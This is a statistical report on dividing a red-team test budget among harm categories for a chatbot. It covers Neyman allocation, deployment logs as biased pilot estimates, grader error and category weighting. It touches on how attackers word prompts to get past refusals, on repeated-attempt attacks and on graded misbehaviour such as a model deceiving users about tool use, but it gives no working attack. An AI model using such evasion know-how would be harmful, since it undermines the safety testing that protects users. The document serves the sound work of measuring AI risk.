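# Setting red-team budgets from deployment logs: Neyman allocation and sensitivity analysis for biased pilot data

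## What red-team budgets, deployment logs and pilot estimates are

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to learn which harmful outputs an attacker could get from it. A developer can run only a limited number of attacks and has to decide how many to use on each kind of harm. In the 1920s and 1930s, survey statisticians worked out a rule for this sort of problem, which is to take more measurements where the results vary more. To follow it, the developer must know how much the results vary before running the attacks. Chatbot developers already have one source of this information in their deployment logs, the stored conversations between their released models and the public. But most of the public are not attackers, and a model may behave quite differently with them.

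Suppose a developer has 1,000 adversarial tests to run on a new chatbot and five categories of harm to cover: self-harm, harassment, violence, sexual content and fraud. Without other information, the developer would run 200 tests in each category. But the developer also has a log of several hundred thousand ordinary conversations with the previous model, in which harassing replies are far more common than replies that help with fraud. The developer must decide whether to move some of the fraud tests to harassment, and if so, how many.

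### Tests, graders and what they cost

In this report, a red-team test is one adversarial prompt or scripted conversation given to the model, together with a yes-or-no verdict on the reply so that results can be counted. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red teaming more broadly, as "emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems".

The yes or no comes from a grader, which may be a person, a short program that looks for certain words, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the grader a judge and distinguishes it from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks company policy. The grader's answer can differ from that standard. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described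 replies that mixed harmful fragments with harmless ones, and models that first refused and then complied. A strict grader and a lenient one will produce different failure rates for the same replies, so anyone comparing a log with a set of tests has to use the same grader on both.

Tests use expert time, human review and model calls, in proportions that vary a good deal. Routine labelling has become cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, human labels cost 8.3 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for 28 dollars, about a tenth of a cent apiece. Grading 1,000 replies at those rates would cost 83 dollars with people and about one dollar with a model, too little in either case to make rationing tests worthwhile. But TikTok comments are short and can be judged without a specialist. *Reality Check* (2025) points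 out that red-teaming needs people with varied backgrounds and domain expertise, and *SAGE* (2025) adds that manual work is slow and wears on the people who must read harmful material all day. The budget limits testing most when a specialist has to write a convincing attack or decide whether the answer would help someone do damage.

### Failure rates and the precision of a test

A category's failure rate is the share of its prompts for which the chosen grader judges the model's output harmful. Each prompt must belong to exactly one category (survey statisticians call categories strata).

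"Its prompts" also needs a definition. Here it means the red-team population, the set of adversarial prompts the developer wants to learn about. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way the evaluator picks the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of some quantity in a population of attacks, and say the evaluator has to specify that population.

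The developer can get one figure for the whole model by averaging the categories' failure rates, weighting each category by its importance, with weights that add up to one.

Variance measures how much individual results scatter. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For a yes-or-no outcome both follow from the failure rate p. Score a harmful reply 1 and any other reply 0, so that the mean is p. A share p of the results then lies at distance 1 − p from the mean, and a share 1 − p lies at distance p. The variance is

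p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If a model fails with probability p, the variance of a single test result is p(1 − p). This is zero when the model always or never fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it fails half the time. For rare failures, it is almost equal to p. If the developer draws n prompts independently and reports the share that failed, that estimate has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, so halving it takes four times as many tests. The formula assumes independent prompts, and fifty rewordings of one attack carry less information than fifty different attacks.

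The following rates for the five categories are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Category | Failure rate under attack | Variance of one result | Standard deviation | Standard error with 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 20% | 0.160 | 0.40 | 2.8 points |
| Violence | 10% | 0.090 | 0.30 | 2.1 points |
| Sexual content | 5% | 0.048 | 0.22 | 1.5 points |
| Self-harm | 2% | 0.020 | 0.14 | 1.0 point |
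| Fraud | 1% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.7 points |

With equal weights, the average failure rate is 7.6%, and its standard error is 0.81 percentage points when each category gets 200 tests. Moving 100 tests from fraud to harassment lowers the standard error to 0.75 points, because the harassment estimate becomes much more precise while the fraud estimate becomes only slightly less so. Under the equal split, the developer would have needed about 150 extra tests to reach the same standard error.

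A developer who misjudged the two categories and moved the 100 tests the other way would get a standard error of 0.98 points, no better than an equal split of about 680 tests. That mistake is equivalent to losing more than 300 tests, while the correct move is equivalent to gaining about 150. The effects differ in size because each category's variance is divided by its number of tests, n, so taking tests away from a highly variable category increases the error more than adding the same number reduces it.

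### Logs as a source of pilot estimates

A pilot estimate is a rough early figure for a category's failure rate or variance, which the planner uses to divide the main tests among categories. It usually comes from a small first round of tests, but sometimes a substitute measure is enough. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty about benchmark questions to plan the testing of a larger model from the same family. On one benchmark, this method gave a mean squared error about 84% of that from uniform sampling, while dividing the questions equally or by group size gave about 91%.

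A deployment log is another stand-in, and a very large one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, after automatic removal of identifying information. Fixed graders checked the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harmful content and misaligned actions such as deceiving the user about tool use. Even a log of that size covers only part of what a model does. This one excluded business accounts, programmatic access, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

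OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replays logged conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use. Ordinary conversations are the right material for that forecast. OpenAI also does red-teaming, which has a different purpose, and the paper presents replay as a complement to it and to targeted evaluations. A developer that does both replay and red-teaming already has the log and the graders, so it can get a rough estimate of the variance from them with almost no extra work.

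It is also safer than it may look, because the developer uses the log only to plan the tests. The published failure rates come from the fresh adversarial tests. If the developer draws the prompts for those tests at random from each category's red-team population, a misleading log cannot bias the rates, but it can lead the developer to waste tests, as in the wrong move above.

### Unmeasured confounding

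A comparison with medicine shows how misleading a log can be. The Women's Health Initiative, an American study of women past menopause, included a randomised trial, which assigned hormones by chance, and an observational study of women who had chosen for themselves whether to take them. *Designing Experiments Informed by Observational Studies* (Rosenman and Owen, 2021) gives the rates of coronary heart disease in both. In the observational study, 1.6% of hormone users developed the disease, against 3.1% of non-users, as if hormones halved the risk. In the trial, the rates were 3.7% with hormones and 3.3% without.

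The women who chose hormones already differed from the others. For instance, they were less likely to be overweight and more likely to have a college degree. Researchers who have recorded weight and education can compare women who are similar in both, but they cannot do this for a difference that nobody recorded. Li (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs*, uses the standard terms overt bias for differences that show in the data and hidden bias for the rest. When an unrecorded difference affects both who ends up in a group and how they fare, statisticians call this unmeasured confounding.

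Someone using those raw figures to plan a new trial would have estimated each group's variance with the formula p(1 − p). For the women who chose for themselves, the formula gives 0.030 in the untreated group, close to the trial's 0.032, but 0.016 in the treated group, less than half the trial's 0.036. This uneven error would distort the division of subjects between the groups, which depends only on the ratio of their standard deviations. If every standard deviation were too small by the same factor, the division would not change.

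The ordinary user in a chatbot log corresponds to the self-selected patient. Two logged prompts about self-harm may match in topic, language and length even though one came from a student writing an essay and the other from someone practised at wording requests to get past a refusal. The log doesn't record intent or skill. If skilled attackers are rare among users and common in the red-team population, the log's failure rate will be too low, and we can't tell from the log by how much.

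Figures that Williams and colleagues give for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show that even the order of the categories can reverse between ordinary traffic and harder prompts. In ordinary traffic, the model produced disallowed sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 replies, eight times the rate for disallowed violent content (13.7). On OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, the model gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual-content prompts. The comparison is loose because the traffic rates are shares of replies on all subjects, so they depend on how often users raise a topic as well as how often the model then fails. Prompts chosen for past failures are also not a random sample of attacks.

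### Where the method comes from

The procedure has three sources. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) dropped the requirement that samples be proportional to stratum size and introduced the optimal division now called Neyman allocation. Tchuprow had already derived it in 1923, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Certain Permutation Inferences in Matched Observational Studies*, Rosenbaum (1987) proposed a way to show how much a conclusion from non-randomised data depends on assumptions about unobserved factors. Rosenman and Owen (2021) combined these two methods to plan experiments. They took pilot variances from observational data, bounded the error that unmeasured confounding of an assumed strength could cause, and chose an allocation that guards against the worst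 case within those bounds.

Applying this combination to red-teaming extends the published work and requires changing one part of it. Rosenman and Owen allow for hidden bias in who received the treatment, but they assume that within each stratum, people in the observational data and people in the planned experiment have the same average outcomes and the same variances. They warn that this assumption is less plausible when an experiment admits only certain kinds of people, and it is in doubt when the two groups are ordinary users and attackers. A red-team version has no treated and untreated groups to compare, and must instead bound the bias in which kinds of prompt reach the log.

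Three recent papers on testing language models adjust their allocation as results arrive, but none takes its pilot estimates from a log of ordinary use, so none has to address how wrong such a log might be. *CART* (2026) moves a red-team budget among 12 risk categories. In one run of 99 rounds, 58 of the 87 probes that followed a first reconnaissance went to the two weakest categories. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), with 50 trials from a pool of 824, achieved 86% of the impact-weighted discovery of failures possible with perfect foresight, against 25% for an equal division. Both methods are designed to find failures rather than measure how common they are. *TS-Neyman* (2026) is designed for measurement and updates a Neyman allocation after each result, but its experiments used two controlled benchmarks and a replay of one dataset of online comments.

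Without the log, the developer would give each category 200 of the 1,000 tests. Using the log may improve on this division, or make it worse if the log is too biased. The developer has to decide how far they can safely depart from 200 tests per category before the tests have shown which is true.

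## Deciding what the tests should estimate, and the allocation that follows

Suppose for now that the log is perfect and the invented failure rates for the five categories are true. The best way to divide 1,000 tests still depends on what the developer wants to learn. To estimate one failure rate for the whole model, they should test harassment most and fraud least. To find out whether the model helps with fraud one time in a hundred or one time in fifty, they should test fraud most and harassment least.

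### The Neyman allocation

Start with the single overall rate. Category k has a weight w_k, a true failure rate p_k and a standard deviation σ_k = √(p_k(1 − p_k)), and it receives n_k of the n tests. The developer multiplies each category's observed failure rate by its weight and adds up the results. If the draws in different categories are independent, the variance of that sum is

V = Σ w_k²σ_k²/n_k.

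The task is to make V as small as possible while the n_k add up to n. One more test in category k lowers V by

w_k²σ_k²/n_k − w_k²σ_k²/(n_k + 1) = w_k²σ_k²/[n_k(n_k + 1)],

which is roughly (w_kσ_k/n_k)². As long as this figure is larger for harassment than for fraud, moving a test from fraud to harassment reduces V. The improvements run out when w_kσ_k/n_k is the same in every category, which means that n_k is proportional to w_kσ_k:

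n_k = n · w_kσ_k / Σ_j w_jσ_j.

This is the Neyman allocation. Putting it back into the formula for V gives

V_min = (Σ w_kσ_k)²/n.

To show that no other division does better, Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the square of a sum of products is never larger than the product of the two sums of squares. Here that means

(Σ w_kσ_k)² = (Σ (w_kσ_k/√n_k) · √n_k)² ≤ (Σ w_k²σ_k²/n_k)(Σ n_k) = V · n,

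so V is at least (Σ w_kσ_k)²/n, and it equals that figure only under the Neyman allocation.

With equal weights, harassment should get 346 tests, violence 259, sexual content 188, self-harm 121 and fraud 86. The standard error of the overall rate falls from 0.81 points to 0.73. The formula rarely gives whole numbers, but *TS-Neyman* shows that assigning tests one at a time, always to the category where the next test lowers V most, gives the best whole-number division. This is the Huntington–Hill method, which the United States uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

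Tests may also differ in price. Cochran assumes a fixed overhead plus a cost c_k for each test in category k. The developer then compares the fall in variance per dollar instead of per test, and the same argument gives

n_k ∝ w_kσ_k/√c_k.

Suppose the budget is $10,000, and a fraud test costs $40 because it needs a specialist, while every other test costs $10. The developer should run about 40 fraud tests instead of 86. Fraud's share of the budget still rises from 9% to 16%, because quadrupling the price only halves the number of fraud tests relative to the other categories. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, applies this cost formula to its groups of questions, after testing 5% of each group to estimate the variances.

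### How much there is to gain

The natural comparison is with proportional allocation, which sets n_k = n·w_k and ignores the standard deviations. Its variance is Σ w_kσ_k²/n. Dividing by V_min gives

Σ w_kσ_k² / (Σ w_kσ_k)² = 1 + CV².

CV is the coefficient of variation of the σ_k, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, both computed using the category weights. The equation holds because the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. If every category has the same standard deviation, CV is zero and the Neyman allocation gains nothing.

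If two equally weighted categories have failure rates of 1% and 20%, their standard deviations are 0.0995 and 0.4, and the Neyman allocation splits the tests about 20/80. 1 + CV² is 1.36, so the variance is about 27% lower than with an even split. With 1,000 tests, the standard error falls from 0.92 percentage points to 0.79. An even split would need about 360 more tests to match that.

The gain shrinks quickly as the failure rates get closer. It is 8% for rates of 5% and 20%, and about 1% for rates of 20% and 50%, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result changes little over the middle of the range. Neyman allocation therefore helps mainly by saving tests in categories where the model almost never fails.

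Cochran illustrates the gain from Neyman allocation by estimating the total population of 64 large American cities in 1930 from a sample of 24. The variance among the 16 biggest cities was almost ten times that among the other 48. A proportional sample of 6 big cities and 18 smaller ones gave a standard error of 1.37 million people. Sampling 12 from each group, which is almost exactly the Neyman allocation, reduced it to 1.04 million.

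Published gains in evaluating text and language models are usually smaller. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) tested the optimal allocation on two datasets using the true variances, which planners don't know in practice. The gains over proportional allocation were modest in both, and the paper recommends proportional allocation as the default. On the benchmark in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, allocating with the exact standard deviations would have reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with proportional allocation.

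Larger gains do occur. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, studied 19 question-answering systems whose answers human reviewers check for support in the cited evidence. They sorted each system's answers into ten groups by an automatic score, and used the scores to guess how much the human verdicts would vary within each group. For one system, this cut the mean squared error by 49.5%. In five of its ten groups the human verdicts did not vary at all, so almost any test there was wasted.

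### Other goals give other allocations

The argument from moving one test at a time applies to any sum of the form Σ a_k/n_k, not only the one with a_k = w_k²σ_k². Setting n_k ∝ √a_k minimises the sum, and the developer's goal determines a_k.

A developer may want to report every category separately, each with the same standard error. Then σ_k²/n_k must be equal across categories, so n_k is proportional to the variance σ_k² instead of the standard deviation, and the weights no longer matter. For the two categories with rates of 1% and 20%, about 6% of the tests go to the first and 94% to the second. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, study this allocation problem when the variances are unknown at the start, and *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2026) continues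 that work.

If the developer reports on each category separately but some categories matter more, it can minimise the weighted sum of the squared errors, Σ w_kσ_k²/n_k. This gives n_k ∝ √w_k·σ_k. The weights have less influence here than in the Neyman formula, which squares them because each weight multiplies the error before the error is squared. For two categories with the same standard deviation and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this allocation divides the tests 3 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 under Neyman allocation.

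Both of these goals measure error in percentage points. But an error of one point means little when the failure rate is 20%, and a great deal when it is 1%. A developer who cares about relative error divides each category's standard error by its failure rate before squaring and adding. The sum to minimise is then Σ (1 − p_k)/(p_k n_k), which gives

n_k ∝ √((1 − p_k)/p_k).

This expression grows as failures become rarer, so the allocation nearly reverses the Neyman split. The 1% category now receives 83% of the tests and the 20% category 17%.

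The table applies these goals to the five categories with equal weights. Rounding leaves one column a test short.

| | Failure rate | Equal split | Best overall rate (Neyman) | Same standard error everywhere | Smallest relative errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 20% | 200 | 346 | 489 | 76 |
| Violence | 10% | 200 | 259 | 275 | 114 |
| Sexual content | 5% | 200 | 188 | 145 | 166 |
| Self-harm | 2% | 200 | 121 | 60 | 266 |
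| Fraud | 1% | 200 | 86 | 30 | 378 |
| Standard error of overall rate | | 0.81 points | 0.73 points | 0.81 points | 1.15 points |

Equal precision suits this problem badly. It gives every category a standard error of 1.8 points, which is fine for harassment but too large to be useful for fraud. If the true fraud rate is 1%, the 30 tests allocated to fraud have a 74% chance of finding no failures. The relative-error allocation estimates fraud much more precisely, but even 378 tests leave a standard error of half a point, which is half the rate itself. This allocation also makes the estimate of the overall rate about as imprecise as an equal split of only 500 tests would.

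A developer who wants both a good estimate of the overall rate and good relative precision might average the two allocations. The average gives every category between 177 and 232 tests, which is almost the equal split they started with. An equal split is therefore a better default than it looks for a developer with both aims. Official statisticians face a similar conflict. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, which describes work at INSEE, the French statistics office, finds that the usual half-and-half mixture of proportional and Neyman allocation is not always the most effective.

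The developer also has to decide what counts as a single test. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, using a setting that makes replies very random. They counted a request as successful if the judge flagged any of its 50 replies, and 83% of the requests succeeded. An earlier study that used a different judge had reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests.

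Counting a prompt as a success if any of several attempts succeeds changes the allocation as well as the rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that every attempt in a category has the same independent chance of success. With ten attempts per prompt, a 1% success rate rises to 10% and a 20% rate rises to 89%. The two categories' standard deviations are nearly equal at those rates, so the Neyman split is 49/51. With 50 attempts, the rates are 39% and almost 100%, and nearly all the tests should go to the category that looked safer on single attempts. A log of single replies could therefore give accurate single-attempt success rates and still lead to the wrong plan for a test that allows 50 attempts.

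### A bad plan costs precision, not validity

Suppose the log is wrong and the developer uses it to allocate tests. They draw n_k prompts at random from category k and record the share that fail. On average, that share equals p_k whether n_k is 5 or 500. The weights do not depend on the numbers of tests, so the weighted sum is also correct on average. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* proves this for any allocation with at least one test in every group. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluating generative AI, reaches the same conclusion about choosing items by an uninformative score: "a poor one compromises efficiency but validity is preserved".

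A short calculation gives the price of a bad plan. Let q_k be the share of tests the developer actually gives to category k, and q*_k the share it would have under the Neyman allocation. Then

V/V_min = 1 + Σ (q_k − q*_k)²/q_k.

Small mistakes add little variance, because the formula squares them. In the two-category example, if the log suggests a rate of 2% for the category whose true rate is 1%, the developer splits the tests 26/74 instead of 20/80, and the variance rises by only 2%. Large mistakes can add much more, especially when they leave a variable category with few tests, since q_k is in the denominator. If the two categories' rates are swapped in the log, the developer splits the tests 80/20, and the variance is 3.3 times the minimum and 2.4 times that of an even split. With the correct rates, the variance would have been 27% lower than with an even split.

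Liu and colleagues found losses of this kind in practice. Allocating by the automatic scores reduced the error for 13 of their 19 systems, but for one it raised the mean squared error by 71.7%. The scores for that system's top group were almost all close to 1, which implied that the human verdicts would hardly vary, so the rule cut the group from 25 tests to 5. But reviewers approved only 77% of the group's answers. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues found that Neyman allocation based on poor estimates could also do worse for image classifiers than drawing images at random without groups.

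*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* limits the damage by adding 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation before dividing the tests. A yes-or-no result never has a standard deviation above 0.5, so if two groups are the same size, one gets at most five tests for every three the other gets. The method's good results therefore come from an allocation much closer to proportional than exact Neyman allocation would be.

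The average is guaranteed to be correct only under certain conditions, the most important being that every category gets some tests. If the log contains no fraud failures, the estimated standard deviation for fraud is zero, and the Neyman formula assigns fraud no tests. A developer who then averages the other four categories will report about 9.3% instead of 7.6%, and running more tests in those categories will not correct the error. The developer needs to reserve some tests for failures nobody has seen yet, though how many is a separate problem. Cochran adds that estimating the standard error requires at least two tests in every category.

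The developer must also fix the numbers of tests before seeing the results, or use methods that account for later changes to them. Planning from a log meets this condition because no logged result enters the final estimate.

Random sampling also does not correct the grader's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured attack success rate as the true rate times the share of successes the grader catches, plus one minus the true rate times the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. With a grader that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the measured rate for harassment would average 19.6%, close to the true 20%. For fraud it would average 2.9%, almost three times the true 1%.

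Pooling test results can easily give harm categories the wrong weights by accident. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, reports that researchers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) computes this rate by dividing all successes by all attempts. This is harmless there because the study sampled harm categories in proportion to their size, which already gives each category its correct weight. Under any other allocation, the pooled rate depends on how many tests each category received.

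For the same model and the same five categories, the expected pooled rate is 7.6% with an equal split, 10.8% with the Neyman allocation, 13.4% with equal standard errors and 4.4% with the relative-error allocation. Suppose the developer tests one version with an equal split, then reduces every failure rate by a quarter and tests the new version with the Neyman allocation chosen for the old one. The pooled rate would rise from 7.6% to 8.1%, although the true average has fallen to 5.7%. Weighting the category rates before adding them up removes this problem.

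### Where the weights come from

So far the five weights have been equal. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they depend on how the categories are drawn. Splitting harassment into racial and sexual harassment would raise its total weight from a fifth to a third. A plain average over all prompts involves a similar choice. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that averaging benchmark scores assumes every question is equally informative about what the test is meant to measure.

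Traffic weights are each category's share of the prompts the model will receive, so the overall rate is the proportion of those prompts that end in a harmful reply. Severity weights give more influence to failures that do more damage, which makes the result an index of concern rather than a frequency. People may reasonably disagree about that index. The weights in this table are also invented.

| | Traffic weight | Tests | Severity weight | Tests |
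|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 40% | 536 | 5% | 111 |
| Violence | 20% | 201 | 20% | 332 |
| Sexual content | 30% | 219 | 10% | 121 |
| Self-harm | 8% | 38 | 35% | 271 |
| Fraud | 2% | 7 | 30% | 165 |
| Overall rate | 11.7% | | 4.5% | |

Self-harm gets seven times as many tests under the severity weights as under the traffic weights, even though the failure rates are the same. A developer who wants to estimate expected damage can weight each category by its traffic times the harm done by a typical failure. If one fraud failure does 50 times as much harm as one harassing reply, fraud would get more weight than harassment despite having a twentieth of the traffic.

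The weights can also decide which model looks safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Anthropic models across ten categories of harm. Fable 5 resisted attacks best in nine of them. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 in seven categories, including economic crime, and better in three, including child safety. Fable 5.1 could therefore rank above Opus 4.8 if child safety were given enough weight, but might not if the categories were weighted equally.

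Taking traffic weights, meaning how often users raise each subject, from the deployment log is riskier than taking standard deviations from it. A wrong standard deviation only changes how the tests are divided among categories, but an error in a weight carries over to the published figure, and running more tests will not correct it. If the figure is supposed to describe attackers, the weights should reflect what attackers ask for, and a log of mostly ordinary users is poor evidence of that. A developer can reduce the problem by publishing each category's failure rate and standard error next to the overall rate, so that readers who prefer other weights can apply their own.

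## Estimating each category's variance from the logs

To estimate each category's standard deviation, the developer grades a sample of its logged conversations, finds the share p that failed, and computes √(p(1 − p)). This is hard to do accurately because ordinary users rarely cause failures. A sample of 10,000 conversations may contain one failure in a category or none, and the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real failures. Ordinary users also behave differently from attackers, which causes a separate bias that a larger log would not remove.

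### From logged turns to a failure rate

The developer begins with a random sample of turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Williams and colleagues drew turns uniformly from recent traffic, kept the earlier conversation as context, and had their graders judge only the final reply. Many developers also keep collections of troublesome conversations. These contain more failures, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on its own deliberately hard cases "are not representative of average production traffic". Turns from one conversation also resemble each other, as rewordings of one attack do, so the developer should spread the sample over many users.

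The replies in the log came from the previous model. The developer can grade them as they are, or replay the same conversations with the new model and grade its replies. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that replay predicted the later failure rate better than the previous model's rate did in only 11 of 20 categories. Replay did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Hateful replies rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, so a standard deviation estimated from GPT-5's replies would be too small by a factor of 1.8.

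Next the developer has to sort the turns into categories by what the user asked. A model that refuses to write a phishing email produces no fraudulent text, so sorting by the reply would leave the refusals out of the fraud category and make the failure rate look far too high. The developer then grades the replies and divides the number of failures in each category by the number of prompts to get its failure rate.

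Published failure rates often divide by all turns on every subject, but Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation among prompts within each category. Suppose a sample of 100,000 turns includes 1,000 prompts about violence, of which 20 got harmful replies, and 100 about self-harm, of which 10 did. The model failed on 2% of the violence prompts and 10% of the self-harm prompts, so the standard deviations within the categories are 0.14 and 0.30. With equal weights, self-harm should get about twice as many tests as violence. Dividing by all 100,000 turns would instead make the failure rate for violence twice the rate for self-harm, and standard deviations computed from those rates would give violence 1.4 times as many tests as self-harm.

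To compare a category's failure rate in the logs with its red-team failure rate, divide its failures by the number of turns in that category, because every red-team prompt in the fraud category, for example, is about fraud. If failures are rare, dividing by all turns instead multiplies the category's estimated standard deviation by roughly √t, where t is the category's share of all turns. Popular subjects then get extra tests because of their popularity. A developer who wants popularity to count should include it in the category weights.

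The failure rate within a category needs to be calculated from failures and messages counted in the same sample. Dividing one published figure by another is a poor way to get it. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 10 in every 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a failure rate of 52%, but the two figures cover different models and use different definitions. Rounding in the 0.01% alone would allow any rate from 35% to more than 100%.

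### Using risk scores to find failures

A uniform sample wastes most of its grading on harmless replies. Social media companies have the same problem when they measure how much prohibited material their users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system draws posts with probability proportional to views times a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models, plus a small allowance that gives every post some chance of selection. A language model then labels each selected post against the policy.

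The sample over-represents high-risk posts, so the system divides each post's contribution by its probability of selection. A post ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. For the same number of labels, this way of sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

A developer can do the same with a chat log, counting each turn once instead of by views. Suppose the log has 10,000 fraud prompts and a lightweight classifier rates 500 of them as risky. Harmful replies followed 40 of the risky prompts and 10 of the others, so the true failure rate is 0.5%. A uniform sample of 500 would find two or three failures, while a sample of 250 risky prompts and 250 others would find about 20. To correct for the uneven sampling, each failure gets a weight of 2 if the prompt was rated risky and 38 if it wasn't. The weighted estimate is still 0.5% on average, and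 its standard error is about a third smaller than the uniform sample's.

If the developer used the classifier's scores as labels, all 500 risky prompts would count as failures, giving a failure rate of 5% and a standard deviation three times its true value. Grading only the risky prompts would give 0.4% and miss the other ten failures, even if every risky prompt were graded. Scores also change when engineers retrain the classifier or move its threshold, so a rate based on them could rise or fall while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

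When scores only guide the sampling, bad scores make the estimate less precise but leave it correct on average, as a bad allocation does. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores progressively less informative. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the confidence intervals became 27% and then 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the scores also reduced precision. Raising them to the fourth power made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few unlikely selections with very large weights dominated the results. The fraud example has a mild version of this problem, since one failure among the lower-risk prompts adds 0.38 percentage points to the estimate.

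### How a large log becomes a small pilot

GPT-5.2 produced disallowed violent content in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies, according to Williams and colleagues. At that rate, a uniform sample of 10,000 replies would contain 1.1 such failures on average, and the chance of finding none is e^(−1.14), or about a third. Two developers who each drew such a sample from the same log could therefore get quite different estimates of the failure rate for violence.

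The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures found. With K failures, the relative error of a small failure rate is about 1/√K. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of the rate, so its relative error is half as large, 1/(2√K). Estimating the standard deviation to within 10% therefore requires about 25 failures, or 220,000 replies at GPT-5.2's rate for violence. OpenAI has enough traffic for this. Williams and colleagues analysed about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and 700,000 replies would contain about 26 self-harm failures at the model's measured rate of 3.7 per 100,000. A company with less traffic may have to plan from two or three failures.

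Sorting the log first makes better use of the grading budget, but the developer can still run out of prompts. If one turn in a thousand concerns fraud, a log of 100,000 turns has 100 fraud prompts. At a failure rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 produced a harmful reply.

### When following the pilot is worse than ignoring it

Plug-in, or feasible, Neyman allocation puts pilot estimates into the Neyman formula as if they were the true values. A category with no observed failures therefore gets no tests, as in the earlier fraud example. Cai and Rafi (2024), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that the method can do damage in other cases too. They study experiments with a treatment group and a control group, but their results also apply to two equally weighted categories because the variance to be minimised has the same form.

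With two groups, even a perfect allocation can at most halve the variance of an equal split, and only when one group does not vary at all. With five equally weighted categories, it can at most reduce that variance to a fifth. An allocation based on a bad pilot, however, can increase the variance without limit.

Plug-in allocation does worst against an equal split when the true standard deviations are similar, because there is little to gain and errors in the pilot still shift tests between categories. In Cai and Rafi's simulations with a pilot of 20 people and equal standard deviations, the plug-in rule raised the mean squared error by 3% for normally distributed outcomes and by up to 26% for outcomes with occasional extreme values. With 50 people, the increase ranged from 1.5% to 13%. Kurtosis measures this tendency toward extreme values and is 3 for a normal distribution. For a yes-or-no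 result it is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, or 98 at a failure rate of 1%, so rare failures are among the harder cases for the plug-in rule.

Cai and Rafi also examined a savings experiment in the Philippines in which kurtosis ranged from 67 to 310. Some groups' standard deviations differed by a factor of three, which should have favoured unequal allocation. Even so, most comparisons would have needed a pilot a quarter to half the size of the whole experiment before the plug-in rule did better than an equal split.

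Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proves a starker result, that the worst-case expected variance of the plug-in rule is infinite for any finite pilot. Suppose a group's true failure rate is q and the pilot has M results from it. The chance that all M results are the same is

q^M + (1 − q)^M,

which may be tiny but is never zero. If it happens in one group and not the other, the first group gets no observations in the main experiment. The planner then cannot estimate that group's rate, and Yamin counts the variance as infinite. An infinite loss makes the average infinite however small its probability. Cai and Rafi instead return to an equal split when a group shows no variation, and they still find no limit on the loss across all kinds of outcomes, because an estimate can be very close to zero without reaching it.

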